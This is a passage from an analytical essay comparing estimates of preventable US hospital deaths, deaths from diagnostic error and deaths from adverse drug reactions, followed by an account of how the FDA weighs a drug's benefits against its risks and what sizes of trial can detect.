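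The percentage also depends on who dies in hospital. The lowest rate among the eight studies, 1.4 percent, comes from Norway, where many people go into hospital for care at the end of life because there are no separate inpatient hospices. These expected deaths lower the preventable share. Excluding them raises it, as in *Problems in care and avoidability of death after discharge from intensive care*, a review of 300 deaths at three English hospitals. The reviewers set aside 50 patients who had left intensive care to receive end-of-life care, and judged that 20 of the other 250 deaths, or 8 percent, were probably avoidable. If fewer Americans go into hospital to die, the American percentage could be well above 3.1.

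The American rate would have to be much higher than the pooled rate to support the largest estimates. Makary and Daniel's figure of 251,454 deaths is more than a third of hospital deaths, which is over eleven times the pooled rate. American hospitals may be worse than European ones, but probably not by that much. *Burden of serious harms from diagnostic error in the USA* (Newman-Toker, Nassery and colleagues, 2023) cites a pooled analysis that found similar rates of diagnostic error and resulting harm in North American and European hospitals.

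Reviewers of deaths also miss errors that nobody wrote down, but this does little to explain why the higher estimates are so much higher, because those come from records too. When a case was uncertain, the nurse in Ottawa also interviewed the staff who had treated the patient, and the reviewers still judged that better care would have prevented few of the deaths.

Leape suspected that reviewers excuse their colleagues. He wrote that the Harvard reviewers had no reason to favour either answer, because nobody yet knew how large the problem was. By 2001 most doctors had heard the published totals and did not want to believe them, and he thought that some of Hayward and Hofer's reviewers must have had at least an unconscious wish to show that things were not so bad. The timing weakens this argument somewhat, because those reviewers worked in the late 1990s and the Institute of Medicine did not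 release its report until November 1999. They were also working on a study whose main purpose was to develop laboratory-based checks on quality. The Harvard results were already public, however, and Leape's suspicion is reasonable given the concern about criticising colleagues in the English study. Hindsight has the opposite effect, because reviewers know that every patient died and may be too ready to blame an error.

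Leape also criticised the sample of elderly veterans and pointed out that only 62 of the 111 deaths had more than one review. The 0.5 percent estimate depended on about seven patients, the 6 percent whom better care would probably have saved. Leape was more willing to accept the 6 percent, which he compared with the Harvard study's 8 percent. He thought the newspapers should have reported that the veterans' study confirmed a high toll. Six percent of 715,000 deaths would be about 43,000, close to the Institute of Medicine's lower figure of 44,000.

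His main objection was ethical. Hospitals are full of very sick people, and he thought it indefensible to suggest that an error matters less because the patient would soon have died anyway. Kavanagh asks whether an airline that lost 200 passengers in a crash would report only 190 deaths because the other ten were old and frail. This is a good reason not to use 7,150 as the whole toll, since that number leaves out patients who would have lived a few weeks longer with better care. It is a weaker objection to 22,165, which includes them. The larger number leaves out patients who would probably have died during the same hospital stay whatever the staff did. The airline comparison does not fit them, because even the frail passengers would have survived the flight.

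Leape thought that counting deaths distracts from preventing them, because an error can teach a hospital the same lesson whether it shortened the patient's life by three hours or three years. Kobewka and colleagues, who found few preventable deaths, agree that hospitals should concentrate on things they can measure more reliably, such as infections and drug errors. A hospital may be able to improve its care without a national death toll, but anyone who cites medicine as a standard for other fields needs to know roughly how much harm it fails to prevent.

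Kavanagh's own estimate is 163,156 preventable deaths a year. It uses only the Inspector General's 2010 report and the North Carolina study, because those reviewers had assessed preventability. James had used both sources, as had Makary and Daniel, so Kavanagh's estimate shares their uncertainty about whether the injury caused the death. In an interview, *Estimating Hospital-Related Deaths Due to Medical Error*, Kavanagh said he believes the total approaches or exceeds 200,000 when missed diagnoses and injuries that appear after discharge are included. He and his co-authors argue that the health-care industry, not patients, should have to produce the data that would settle the matter. They point out that even 25,000 deaths a year would average about five per American hospital, according to Medical Xpress (2017).

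### Deaths from missed diagnoses

Missed diagnoses are especially hard to count because a patient's record may describe only the disease the doctors thought the patient had. Many also happen outside hospital. If a doctor at a clinic mistakes a stroke for harmless dizziness and the patient dies at home, reviewers of hospital deaths will never see the record.

Newman-Toker and colleagues estimated that missed or delayed diagnoses lead to 371,000 deaths and 424,000 permanent disabilities a year in the United States, across hospitals, emergency departments and clinics. These figures come from a model, which for stroke starts with hospital data suggesting that about 952,000 Americans have one each year. Earlier studies suggest that doctors miss 17.5 percent of strokes or recognise them too late, which gives 166,000 errors. Across five studies of diagnostic errors in general, 30.8 percent of the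 errors had led to death or permanent disability. Newman-Toker and colleagues raised this rate for stroke, using malpractice claims to judge how much more serious a missed stroke is than a typical missed disease. They estimated that 94,000 people a year are killed or permanently disabled as a result of these errors, or 9.8 percent of everyone who has a stroke.

They did the same for 14 other diseases, including sepsis, pneumonia and lung cancer, and used average error rates for the remaining vascular diseases, infections and cancers. This gave 603,000 serious harms. Earlier research suggested that these three groups of diseases account for 75.8 percent of serious harm from diagnostic error, so they divided 603,000 by 0.758 to cover all diseases and got 795,000. They then assumed, based on earlier studies, that 46.7 percent of the people harmed had died, which gave 371,000 deaths.

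The weakest part of the model is the 30.8 percent, which affects every disease in it. *How safe is the diagnostic process in healthcare?*, an editorial by Marang-van de Mheen, Thomas and Graber (2023), points out that this figure comes from only 374 cases of serious harm. In two of the five studies, researchers had asked doctors to recall a diagnostic error, and doctors are probably more likely to remember one that ended badly. Two others selected records that contained warning signs of harm. The fifth used voluntary incident reports and probably found too little harm, but Marang-van de Mheen and colleagues think the other four probably found too much.

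Marang-van de Mheen and colleagues also question the number of patients in the model. Newman-Toker and colleagues counted a disease if the hospital listed it as the main diagnosis or the first secondary one, and applied the same rate of harm to both. A missed secondary illness is likely to do less damage, and American hospitals have a financial incentive to record many secondary diagnoses. Counting only main diagnoses reduces the estimate to 549,000 serious harms, including about 256,000 deaths. Marang-van de Mheen and colleagues consider this estimate closer to the truth, and still see it as evidence of a serious problem.

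Even the lower number does not measure how many patients a correct diagnosis would have saved. Some people with a torn aorta die even when doctors recognise it at once, and the studies did not compare the patients with similar ones who were diagnosed in time. Marang-van de Mheen and colleagues therefore prefer to say that diagnostic errors contribute to these deaths. Newman-Toker and colleagues acknowledge that they are uncertain how many of the deaths are preventable and how much longer the patients would have lived. They reply that early diagnosis is known to make a large difference for some diseases, and that patients with an ischaemic stroke, in which a clot blocks blood to the brain, do about five times better when doctors diagnose it correctly at first.

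Newman-Toker and colleagues also compared their results with other evidence. Their estimate of 371,000 deaths would be 14.1 percent of all American deaths in 2014, but hospital autopsies suggest that misdiagnosis accounts for 8.4 percent. Their other estimate, based on main diagnoses, is closer, at 9.8 percent. For hospital inpatients alone, their model gives about 105,000 deaths, compared with estimates of 82,000 based on autopsies and 72,000 based on studies of adverse events. These figures give some support to the model's hospital estimate, which is less than a third of its total.

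They are still hard to reconcile with the reviews of deaths. Even 72,000 is more than three times the 22,165 that Rodwin and colleagues estimated for errors of every kind. Hogan and colleagues told their reviewers to include missed diagnoses, so leaving them out doesn't fully explain the gap. Part of the reason is probably that a missed diagnosis can contribute to the death of someone who had less than a 50% chance of surviving anyway. Reviewers may also overlook missed diagnoses when there is no autopsy.

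Adding the 371,000 to another estimate would count many deaths twice. The Institute of Medicine's figures already include diagnostic errors in hospital, and James made a separate allowance for them. Deaths that followed an error at a clinic may also appear in both totals, because a patient whose doctor misses sepsis may reach hospital days later and die there. In the first English study, 13 of the 52 preventable deaths involved problems in care before admission. The totals also use different standards for deciding whether an error caused a death, so their sum would not be meaningful even with the overlap removed.

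| Estimate | American deaths a year | Whose deaths it counts | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Institute of Medicine | 44,000 to 98,000 | Hospital patients with a preventable injury that led to death | Reviews of admissions in three states |
| James | 210,000 to 440,000 | Patients whose deaths were hastened by preventable harm in hospital, including some who died after discharge | Four reviews of admissions; the upper figure adds an allowance for missing harm |
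| Makary and Daniel | 251,454 | Hospital patients with a supposedly preventable injury linked to their death | Three of the same reviews, plus billing data |
| Kavanagh | 163,156 | Hospital patients with a preventable injury linked to their death | Two of the same reviews |
| Rodwin and colleagues, all patients | 22,165 | Hospital patients whom better care would probably have saved, even briefly | Eight reviews of deaths in Europe and Canada |
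| Rodwin and colleagues, longer survival | 7,150 | The same, but only patients expected to live more than three months | Apparently five deaths in Ottawa |
| Newman-Toker and colleagues, all settings | 371,000 | Patients anywhere whose deaths followed a missed or late diagnosis | A model based on disease rates |
| Newman-Toker and colleagues, hospital inpatients | 72,000 to 105,000 | Hospital inpatients whose deaths followed a missed or late diagnosis | The model, with autopsy and adverse-event studies for comparison |

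## Deaths from medicines, including those used correctly

Most of the deaths counted so far involved an error, but a medicine can also kill a patient when nobody has made one. Warfarin prevents strokes by making the blood slower to clot, and its most common adverse reaction is bleeding. A patient can take it for a good reason, at the right dose and with regular blood tests, and still die of a bleed in the brain.

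Deaths from medicines matter most for the comparison with AI because they are part of the harm that regulators allow when they approve a medicine, unlike deaths from surgical errors. Nobody has a reliable count. Published figures for the United States range from 206 to about 250,000 deaths a year, mainly because researchers include different kinds of death and find them in different ways.

### The estimate of 106,000 deaths

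The best-known estimate comes from Lazarou, Pomeranz and Corey (1998), in *Incidence of Adverse Drug Reactions in Hospitalized Patients*. They pooled 39 American studies in which researchers followed hospital patients to look for adverse drug reactions. They excluded errors in giving a drug, overdoses, drug abuse, cases in which patients had not taken the drug as directed, and reactions that the patient's illness could have explained.

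Sixteen of the studies had data on deaths. Some covered reactions that began in hospital, and others reactions that led to admission. Lazarou and colleagues calculated a death rate for each group, added the two rates, and applied the total to all American hospital admissions in 1994. The Centre for Reviews and Dissemination at the University of York gives the breakdown in its critical abstract of the study, also titled *Incidence of adverse drug reactions in hospitalized patients*.

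| Where the reaction began | Patients studied | Share who died of a reaction | Deaths estimated for 1994 |
|---|---|---|---|
| In hospital | 28,872 | 0.19% | 63,000 |
| Before admission | 17,753 | 0.13% | 43,000 |
| Both | 46,625 | 0.32% | 106,000 (76,000 to 137,000) |

This would make adverse drug reactions somewhere between the fourth and the sixth leading cause of death in the country.

In *Adverse Drug Events* (2000), the General Accounting Office, which investigates for Congress, examined the estimate and found that the 16 studies had recorded only 78 deaths in total, so each one represents about 1,400 deaths in the national figure. More than 40 percent of the 78 came from one study published in 1973. The four studies published after 1976 contributed five deaths, so the figure for 1994 mostly describes patients treated at least twenty years earlier. Doctors had since begun using drugs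 more intensively, so the old data could make the estimate too low as easily as too high.

Lazarou and colleagues replied that they had since analysed unpublished data from 32 studies in other industrialised countries and found no trend over time in the rate of fatal reactions. This is some reassurance, but they used foreign data because they thought the recent American studies had too little data on deaths to give a reliable rate. Their original paper had also found no significant trend, a result they called surprising given how much hospitals had changed.

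According to the York abstract, the studies also included too many medical wards and teaching hospitals, and their patients differed from the US average in sex and length of stay. Length of stay matters because, together with the number of drugs a patient received, it explained 43 percent of the variation between studies in the rate of reactions in hospital. York still thought the paper's cautious conclusions were valid.

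David Bates, a Harvard researcher on drug injuries, wrote in an accompanying editorial that pooling small and dissimilar studies "does not necessarily bring one closer to the truth" (Los Angeles Times, 1998). In *Adverse Drug Reactions in Hospitalized Patients*, Kvasz, Allen and colleagues re-examined the source studies and the pooling methods and judged the conclusions invalid.

Later studies mostly point to a lower toll. *Epidemiology of drug‐related deaths in European hospitals*, a review of six studies, found that medicines had caused the deaths of 0.13 percent of hospital patients, less than half the American rate of 0.32 percent. The European rate would give about 43,000 deaths among the roughly 33 million admissions behind the 1994 estimate. But the European researchers relied on existing records and could have missed reactions that a team following the patients would have noticed.

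*Drug-related deaths among inpatients* (Patel, Patel and Bhalla, 2022) pooled 23 studies from the United States and elsewhere and attributed 5.6 percent of hospital deaths to drugs. With 715,000 hospital deaths a year, that is about 40,000. Bond and Raehl (2006), quoted by Drug Policy Facts in *Adverse Drug Reaction Deaths in US Hospitals*, produced a much lower estimate. They found that patients who had an adverse drug reaction in hospital had about 20 percent higher odds of dying, and extrapolated this to 8,336 deaths a year. Their figure covers only reactions that occurred in hospital, so it is comparable to the 1998 paper's figure of 63,000, not 106,000.

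### Why death certificates give a smaller number

The Institute of Medicine cites a count of 7,391 deaths from medication errors in 1993, taken from death certificates. The count includes accidental drug poisonings that resulted from acknowledged errors by patients or medical staff. According to a university press release on Newswise, these were mistakes in the type of medicine or the dose.

The estimate of 106,000 is about 14 times the death-certificate count of 7,391, but the two figures cover mostly different deaths. The certificate count could include someone who died after a nurse gave the wrong drug, a case Lazarou and colleagues would have excluded. They would have included someone who bled to death on a correct dose of warfarin, a death the certificate count would leave out.

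The way each team found the deaths probably explains even more of the gap. Chyka (2000), in *How many deaths occur annually from adverse drug reactions*, searched death certificates from 1995 for adverse drug reactions, which Lazarou and colleagues had also tried to measure. Chyka found 206 deaths nationwide, about one five-hundredth of their estimate. A doctor who certifies the death of a patient on warfarin can accurately write "cerebral haemorrhage" without mentioning the drug. Poisonings are easier to recognise because a blood test may show a lethal level of a drug.

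Death certificates record some drug deaths much better than others. *Surveillance of prescription drug-related mortality using death certificate data* (2007) lists 25,031 deaths in 2003 with a prescription drug as the underlying cause, up from 16,135 in 1999. Most of the codes were for poisoning, which includes suicides and accidental overdoses. Among the codes for harm from a drug in therapeutic use, anticoagulants such as warfarin accounted for the most deaths.

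### What reports to the FDA can show

Chyka also found 6,894 deaths in the FDA's database of suspected drug injuries for 1995, 34 times as many as on the certificates. Each report records only someone's suspicion that a drug was responsible, so the total may include patients who died of the illness that the drug was treating.

The GAO cites an estimate that the database contains only 1 to 10 percent of adverse events. That range is too wide to correct the count of 6,894 deaths reliably. The corrected figure could be anything from about 69,000 to 690,000, and even that assumes people report deaths as rarely as they report other injuries. The reports are also unrepresentative. Doctors report more injuries from new drugs than from old ones, and more from the products of companies with large monitoring programmes.

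In March 1999, FDA advisers reviewed the safety of troglitazone, a diabetes drug that had caused liver failure in some patients, but could not establish how many had been affected. An FDA epidemiologist's estimate of the deaths and liver transplants differed tenfold from the manufacturer's, even though liver failure is rare and serious enough for doctors to notice.

Changes in the number of reports are also hard to interpret. *Serious adverse drug events reported to the Food and Drug Administration, 1998-2005* found a marked increase in reported deaths and serious injuries. Drugs may have done more harm, but Americans may also have taken more of them, or doctors and companies may have become more willing to file reports. When the reports suggest a new kind of injury, the FDA can investigate it in health insurers' records, which show how many patients took the drug.

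### How much drug harm is preventable

Even the estimate of 106,000, which excludes several kinds of error, includes some harm from incorrect use. Lazarou and colleagues used the World Health Organization's definition of an adverse drug reaction, which can include cases where a doctor prescribes a normal dose to a patient whose kidneys cannot clear it, or fails to order blood tests that would have given warning.

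Hakkarainen, Hedna and colleagues (2012), in *Percentage of Patients with Preventable Adverse Drug Reactions*, pooled studies that used this definition or a similar one and assessed each case separately. They found that 52 percent of the reactions that brought patients to hospital were preventable, as were 45 percent of those that began during a stay. These shares may be somewhat high, because they include reactions that reviewers called only "possibly" preventable. The shares are for reactions of all kinds, since the review excluded studies that looked only at fatal ones. But Patel and colleagues reached a similar result for deaths, judging almost half preventable.

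If about half of 40,000 drug deaths a year are unpreventable, around 20,000 American hospital patients die each year from medicines even though reviewers can find nothing that staff should have done differently. The same share of 106,000 would be over 50,000. Both numbers are rough. The lower one also implies that nearly 20,000 drug deaths a year are preventable, almost as many as the 22,165 preventable deaths that Rodwin and colleagues estimated for all medical care. So the reviewers in the drug studies probably required less evidence that the drug had caused the death, or that better care would have prevented it.

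The largest pooled study of medication harm, *Preventable medication harm across health care settings* (Hodkinson, Tyler and colleagues, 2020), covers harm of any severity. It combined 81 studies of 285,687 patients and found that 9 percent had suffered some harm from medication and 3 percent had suffered preventable harm. About 6 percent were therefore harmed only in ways that reviewers did not consider preventable.

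The rate of preventable harm ranged from 0.02 to 27.1 percent across studies, and almost none of this variation was due to chance. The rate was 11 percent in units for elderly patients and 2 percent in general hospitals. Prescribing and monitoring were the most common sources of preventable harm, while pharmacists' dispensing mistakes caused very little of it.

About 26 percent of the preventable harm was severe or life-threatening, compared with 14 percent of all medication harm. Severe harm may therefore be preventable more often than mild harm, although the two percentages come from different sets of studies. If so, the unpreventable share of deaths is smaller than the unpreventable share of injuries.

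In the introduction to their study, Hodkinson and colleagues attribute up to 98,000 deaths to medication and call medication errors the third most common cause of death in the United States. They did not estimate a death toll themselves. In earlier estimates, that number and ranking applied to medical errors of every kind.

### Emergency visits and the latest death toll

The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) has better data on injuries outside hospital, because it monitors emergency departments at a representative sample of hospitals. CDC's *FastStats*, as of August 2026, lists more than 1.5 million emergency visits a year for adverse drug events, almost 500,000 of which lead to hospital admission. People aged 65 and over make more than 600,000 of the visits. Anticoagulants cause about 21 percent of visits, diabetes drugs such as insulin 14 percent, and antibiotics 13 percent.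 Doctors have used all three kinds for decades, and the drugs' main dangers are well known.

The most detailed figures date from 2017 to 2019. *A call to action for adverse drug event (ADE) detection and prevention* (2025) repeats them, giving 6.1 emergency visits a year for every 1,000 people, with 38.6 percent leading to admission. In a population of about 327 million, that would be two million visits, noticeably more than the CDC's round number. About two-thirds of the visits followed therapeutic use, according to NEJM Journal Watch, and the rest followed misuse, self-harm, accidental overdose, or a child finding the medicine. Therapeutic use is a broader category than correct use, since a patient may follow the instructions for a drug that the doctor should not have prescribed.

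These figures do not include a death toll. The most prominent recent one comes from the American Society of Pharmacovigilance, which began a "Third Cause Campaign" in March 2025 with an estimate of about 250,000 deaths a year from adverse drug events. According to Practical Neurology's *New Analysis Suggests Adverse Drug Events Are the 3rd Leading Cause*, the total combines adverse reactions with prescribing errors, interactions between drugs, overdoses, and misuse. It is close to Makary and Daniel's 251,454, but the two estimates cover different deaths. Many of the deaths in the new estimate may be unrelated to hospital care, and Makary and Daniel's includes deaths from surgical injuries.

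| Deaths a year | Source | What the figure covers |
|---|---|---|
| 206 | Chyka, death certificates for 1995 | Deaths certified as adverse drug reactions |
| 6,894 | Chyka, FDA reports for 1995 | Deaths that someone suspected a drug had caused |
| 7,391 | Institute of Medicine, death certificates for 1993 | Accidental poisonings from acknowledged errors |
| 8,336 | Bond and Raehl, in Drug Policy Facts | Extra deaths among patients who had a reaction in hospital |
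| 25,031 | *Surveillance of prescription drug-related mortality*, death certificates for 2003 | Deaths with a prescription drug as the underlying cause, including overdoses and suicides |
| About 40,000 | Rate from Patel and colleagues, applied to 715,000 deaths | Hospital deaths that reviewers attributed to drugs |
| 106,000 | Lazarou and colleagues, for 1994 | Fatal adverse drug reactions in hospital patients, excluding several kinds of error |
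| About 250,000 | American Society of Pharmacovigilance, in Practical Neurology | Drug deaths of all kinds, including errors and misuse |

### Drugs that cause a common illness

All these methods depend on someone connecting an injury with a drug. This is relatively easy when the injury is rare. Suppose four million people take a drug for a year, and it causes liver failure in one in 10,000 of them. There will be 400 cases of something that doctors hardly ever see in otherwise healthy people, and some of the doctors will suspect the drug.

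Suppose instead the drug raises the risk of a heart attack by half, in patients who already have a 1 percent chance of one each year. The four million patients would have had 40,000 heart attacks anyway, and now they have 60,000. The drug has caused 20,000 heart attacks, fifty times the number of liver failures, but nothing distinguishes them from the other 40,000. A doctor with 100 patients on the drug would see an average of one and a half heart attacks a year instead of one. A trial with 2,000 patients in each group would expect 15 heart attacks instead of 10 over six months, and a difference that small could easily be due to chance.

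Doctors gave some heart attack survivors drugs to suppress irregular heart rhythms. These rhythms are dangerous in such patients, so doctors plausibly expected the drugs to save lives. The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial, which was randomised, found that the drugs instead doubled the risk of cardiac arrest and death. Doctors had not noticed the harm before the trial because people with heart disease often have irregular rhythms and heart attacks anyway. The GAO cites an estimate that the drugs had caused up to 50,000 premature deaths.

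Rofecoxib, which Merck sold as Vioxx, is the more famous example. It was one of the COX-2 inhibitors, painkillers that companies had designed to do less damage to the stomach and intestines than older anti-inflammatory drugs such as ibuprofen. By one estimate, that damage was killing 16,500 American arthritis patients a year. In January 2000 the GAO mentioned the new class as an example of how drug development could reduce adverse reactions. Merck withdrew rofecoxib in 2004, after a trial found that it increased the risk of heart attack and stroke.

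Researchers have disputed how many people rofecoxib harmed, and this is hard to settle because nobody can tell which heart attacks it caused. Any estimate has to combine the number of people who took the drug, their risk of a heart attack without it, and the increase in risk found in a trial or in patients' records. In the invented example above, changing the increase from a half to a quarter would reduce the toll from 20,000 to 10,000. The increase may depend on the dose, and on whether researchers compare the drug with a placebo or with another painkiller that carries some risk of its own.

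Harm of this kind does not fit the distinction between accepted harm and harm tolerated by default. Nobody knew about the extra deaths until the arrhythmia trial, so no regulator could have weighed them against the drugs' benefits. Reviewers of hospital records would probably have attributed the deaths to heart disease, so the estimates in the table may leave out some of the most lethal failures of drug approval.

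### Prescribed opioids and the meaning of correct use

It is difficult to say which deaths from opioid painkillers followed correct use. If a patient takes the prescribed dose after an operation and stops breathing in her sleep, she has had an adverse drug reaction. If she dies after taking two extra tablets because the prescribed dose no longer controls the pain, Lazarou and colleagues would exclude her death as an overdose. But opioids lose some of their effect with repeated use, and patients can become dependent on them at prescribed doses. Her overdose may therefore result from months of correct use.

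Other deaths are less directly connected to the original prescription. A patient may combine the tablets with alcohol, or a relative may take what is left in the bottle. Someone who became dependent on a prescribed opioid may die years later from a drug bought on the street. In each case the prescriber may have followed the guidance of the time, though that guidance may have been wrong.

Death certificates do not resolve these differences, because their codes distinguish accidental from intentional poisoning but do not record whether a doctor had prescribed the drug to the person who died. In the 2007 study of certificates, opioids and other narcotics were among the drugs involved in the most poisoning deaths, and deaths from methadone poisoning rose by 275 percent between 1999 and 2003. David Phillips, who led the research behind the figure of 7,391, later found that deaths from medication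 mistakes at home had risen from 1,132 in 1983 to 12,426 in 2004. But that study counted overdoses and the mixing of prescription drugs with alcohol or street drugs, according to HeraldNet's *Deadly drug errors at home on the rise*. Phillips blamed the rise on a shift of responsibility from medical staff to patients.

There is a case for excluding overdose deaths, because no trial can predict what someone will do with stolen drugs. Anyone measuring how well trials predict a drug's effects on patients who follow the instructions should leave these deaths out.

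But companies and regulators have sometimes treated predictable misuse as a reason to remove a drug. The manufacturer of bromfenac, a painkiller, withdrew it because doctors kept prescribing courses longer than ten days despite the FDA's warning. Terfenadine, an antihistamine, left the market after warnings and new labels failed to stop people from taking it with other medicines that made it dangerous to the heart. Both drugs might have been safe enough if everyone had followed the instructions. If predictable misuse counts, a tally of the harm that drug approval allows should include at least the opioid overdoses that stemmed from a legitimate prescription, but death certificates do not record enough to show how many there are.

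## How much risk drug regulators accept

When the FDA reviews an opioid painkiller, it considers the risks of misuse, addiction, accidental exposure and overdose, both for patients and for other people who may get hold of the drug. But the FDA's *Benefit-Risk Assessment for New Drug and Biological Products* (2023), which explains how the agency decides whether to approve a drug, sets no limit on the number of deaths an opioid or any other drug may cause.

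The FDA weighs benefit against risk separately for each drug and each use, and the number of patients does not change the balance. Suppose a drug saves ten people for every one it kills. Among 10,000 patients it might save ten and kill one, and among ten million it would save 10,000 and kill 1,000. More people die in the second case, but the drug is just as good a choice for each patient. Medicines may kill around 20,000 American hospital patients a year without any mistake by staff, but no regulator approved that total. It results from many separate decisions, and the guidance does not require the FDA to add up the deaths from all of them before it approves another drug.

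### The benefit-risk framework

FDA reviewers set out their reasoning in the Benefit-Risk Framework, a table with rows for the condition, the current treatments, the benefit, and the risk. In each row they write the evidence and its uncertainties in one column and their conclusions in the other. They then write an overall conclusion.

Regulators first consider how many people have the condition, how it progresses, and whether it kills, disables or only causes discomfort. Then they consider the existing treatments, including drugs prescribed off-label and treatments other than drugs. A new drug has a stronger case if many patients do not respond to these treatments or cannot tolerate them.

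To judge a drug's benefit, reviewers consider how well the company designed its trials and whether the results matter to patients. Longer survival does, but a better laboratory result matters only if it predicts better health. Reviewers also look at how large the effect is, how long it lasts, and whether some patients gain much more than others.

To assess the risk, regulators consider how severe each harm is, how often it happens, whether it is reversible, and how sure they are that the drug causes it. They also ask whether doctors could predict or prevent the harm, and whether ordinary patients will get the careful monitoring that trial patients had. The FDA can respond to a risk by putting a warning on the label, requiring further studies, or restricting how doctors and pharmacies supply the drug.

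The first two rows can determine the outcome. Suppose a drug causes fatal liver failure in one patient in 10,000. If it treats hay fever, the FDA would probably refuse it, because patients have many safer options. If it treats a cancer that kills half of patients within a year and has no other effective treatment, the same risk would hardly matter. The FDA says it is also likely to tolerate less risk from preventive medicines, since the people who take them may be healthy.

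The FDA may approve a drug for a serious disease with no good treatment while it still knows relatively little about the drug's harms, and it may accept small trials for a rare disease. For a mild condition with several treatments, it would probably want to know more first.

Several things can justify approving a drug despite a serious risk. The drug may work in patients for whom other treatments have failed, or a lower dose may keep most of the benefit. The FDA can limit approval to a group of patients who have more to gain or less to lose. Approval may also be easier to justify if patients can tell early whether the drug is relieving their symptoms, because those it doesn't help can stop before they have run much of the risk.

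The FDA weighs a drug's benefits against its risks for the intended patients as a group, so it may refuse a drug that some of them would willingly take. This can happen when most patients would gain little and nobody can tell in advance who would gain more. The agency considers studies of which risks patients would accept, but such studies cannot make up for a lack of evidence that the drug works.

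The framework does not specify, for example, how many prevented relapses would justify one death. A company may submit a calculation that puts benefits and risks on one scale, and the FDA may use it, but the result does not determine the decision. The agency writes that the assessment "inevitably involves a qualitative, subjective judgment". Two panels could therefore follow the framework properly and disagree about the same drug. The FDA's tolerance for risk is also hard to apply in another field, because the framework lists what reviewers should consider but not how much weight to give each consideration.

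### What the trials cannot detect

Reviewers can only weigh the harms they know about, and what they know depends partly on how many people have taken the drug. Regulators in the United States, the European Union and Japan agreed on the usual numbers through the International Conference on Harmonisation. *The Extent of Population Exposure to Assess Clinical Safety* (1995) gives those numbers for drugs that patients take for more than six months for conditions that are not life-threatening. Before approval, a company will normally have given the drug to about 1,500 people. Between 300 and 600 patients should have taken it for six months, and 100 for at least a year.

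ICH expects trials of this size to give a good picture of harms that affect about 1 percent of patients within three months, but not of harms that affect fewer than one patient in 1,000.

When no patient in a trial has suffered a particular harm, researchers can still calculate how common it might be. If the drug harms a proportion *p* of patients, the chance that none of *n* patients is harmed is (1 − *p*)^*n*, or roughly e^(−*np*) when *p* is small. This chance falls to 5 percent when *np* is about 3, so researchers who see no cases among *n* patients can be 95 percent confident that the true rate is no higher than about 3/*n*. Statisticians call this the rule of three. ICH uses the same reasoning when it says that 100 patients without a serious adverse event in a year give reasonable assurance that the yearly rate is no greater than 3 percent.

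| Patients with no cases | Highest plausible rate | Cases at that rate among 10 million users |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3 in 100 | 300,000 |
| 1,500 | 1 in 500 | 20,000 |
| 3,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 10,000 |
| 30,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 1,000 |

The last column gives the most harm consistent with the trial, so the actual number will usually be much lower, and often zero. But small trials can easily miss a harm that matters. If a drug causes liver failure in one patient in 10,000, a company that tests it on 1,500 people has an 86 percent chance of seeing no cases. Among ten million users, the drug would cause 1,000 cases.

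The calculation also applies only to the period in which patients took the drug. Data from 100 people who took it for a year cannot show which harms would first appear in the third year. ICH judged that most adverse events first appear within a few months, though it acknowledged that evidence on timing was incomplete.

ICH recommends larger or longer trials for some drugs, including those with a small benefit, preventive treatments that help only a few of the healthy people who take them, and drugs that may cause delayed harm, judging by similar products or animal studies. A company may also need a larger trial if its drug could cause more cases of an illness that is already common among the patients. For example, the rule of three can't show whether a drug causes heart attacks in people with diabetes, because some of them will have heart attacks whether they take the drug or not.

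### The limits for diabetes drugs

In 2008 the FDA set numerical limits for this kind of harm. It approves drugs for type 2 diabetes if they lower blood sugar, which should reduce complications such as damage to the eyes and kidneys. But cardiovascular disease is the leading cause of death in people with diabetes, and a drug could lower their blood sugar while giving more of them heart attacks. *FDA guidance on cardiovascular risk of antidiabetic therapies* (Bailey, 2019) reports that findings on the diabetes drug rosiglitazone and a trial of intensive blood-sugar control had made long-standing concerns more urgent.

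The FDA's *Diabetes Mellitus* (2008) told companies to compare the rate of cardiovascular deaths, heart attacks and strokes among patients on the new drug with the rate among patients on a placebo or another treatment. Dividing the first rate by the second gives the risk ratio. A ratio of 1 means the drug makes no difference, and 1.3 means 30 percent more events.

The FDA set its limits on the upper end of the 95 percent confidence interval for this ratio. Before applying for approval, a company had to show that the upper end was below 1.8. If it was between 1.3 and 1.8, the FDA could approve the drug, but the company would generally have to run another trial afterward to show that it was below 1.3.

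Suppose patients on the comparison treatment have 20 events per 1,000 patient-years (for example, 1,000 patients treated for a year each). At a ratio of 1.3, patients on the new drug would have 26. If a million people took the drug, there would be 6,000 additional events a year. At a ratio of 1.8, there would be 16,000.

A company had to show that 6,000 additional heart attacks, strokes and deaths a year were unlikely, so the FDA was not accepting that much harm. A drug with a true ratio of 1.3 would have had only about one chance in 40 of passing. The FDA also wrote that an estimated ratio of 1.5 would not be reassuring, even if the upper end of the interval was below 1.8.

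In practice, the limits determined how much evidence a company had to collect. If a drug has no effect on the heart and the company divides patients equally between two groups, the number of events it needs for a 90 percent chance of passing is roughly

4 × (1.96 + 1.28)² / (ln *L*)²

where *L* is the limit. This gives about 122 events for a limit of 1.8 and 611 for 1.3. At 20 events per 1,000 patient-years, the company would need about 6,000 patient-years of data for the first limit and more than 30,000 for the second.

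With 611 events, a drug could pass with an estimated ratio of up to about 1.1. A ratio of 1.1 would mean 2,000 additional events a year among a million users, although an estimate that close to 1 could also be due to chance. The 2,000 figure is probably a better indication than 6,000 of how much harm the FDA was prepared to risk.

In questions to its advisers in 2018, the FDA described the limit of 1.3 as the test for "no unacceptable increase in cardiovascular risk". By then companies had completed many of the trials. The FDA's *Type 2 Diabetes Mellitus* (2020) reports that none of these had found a higher risk of ischaemic events, such as heart attacks caused by a blocked artery, and that some had found a lower risk.

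With this draft, the agency withdrew the 2008 guidance and proposed minimum amounts of evidence instead. The draft recommends that companies have at least 4,000 patient-years of experience with the drug, with at least 1,500 patients who have taken it for a year and 500 who have taken it for two. It also recommends that the trials include enough older patients and patients with heart or kidney disease. It sets no general limit on the risk ratio, though the FDA may still tell a company to rule out a particular risk. The limits of 1.8 and 1.3 lasted about eleven years and covered one kind of harm from one class of drugs.

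### Why natalizumab came back and RotaShield did not

For most drugs, the only evidence of how much risk the FDA accepts is its decisions. Natalizumab, which Biogen sells as Tysabri, treats multiple sclerosis (MS), a disease in which the immune system damages the brain and spinal cord. The FDA approved it in November 2004 under its accelerated procedure. *Progressive Multifocal Leukoencephalopathy (PML) in Natalizumab-Treated Patients*, Jones and Katz's account from the agency's neurology division, reports that about 1,100 patients with MS had by then taken the drug for a year or more, and that none had developed PML, a brain infection that is often fatal.

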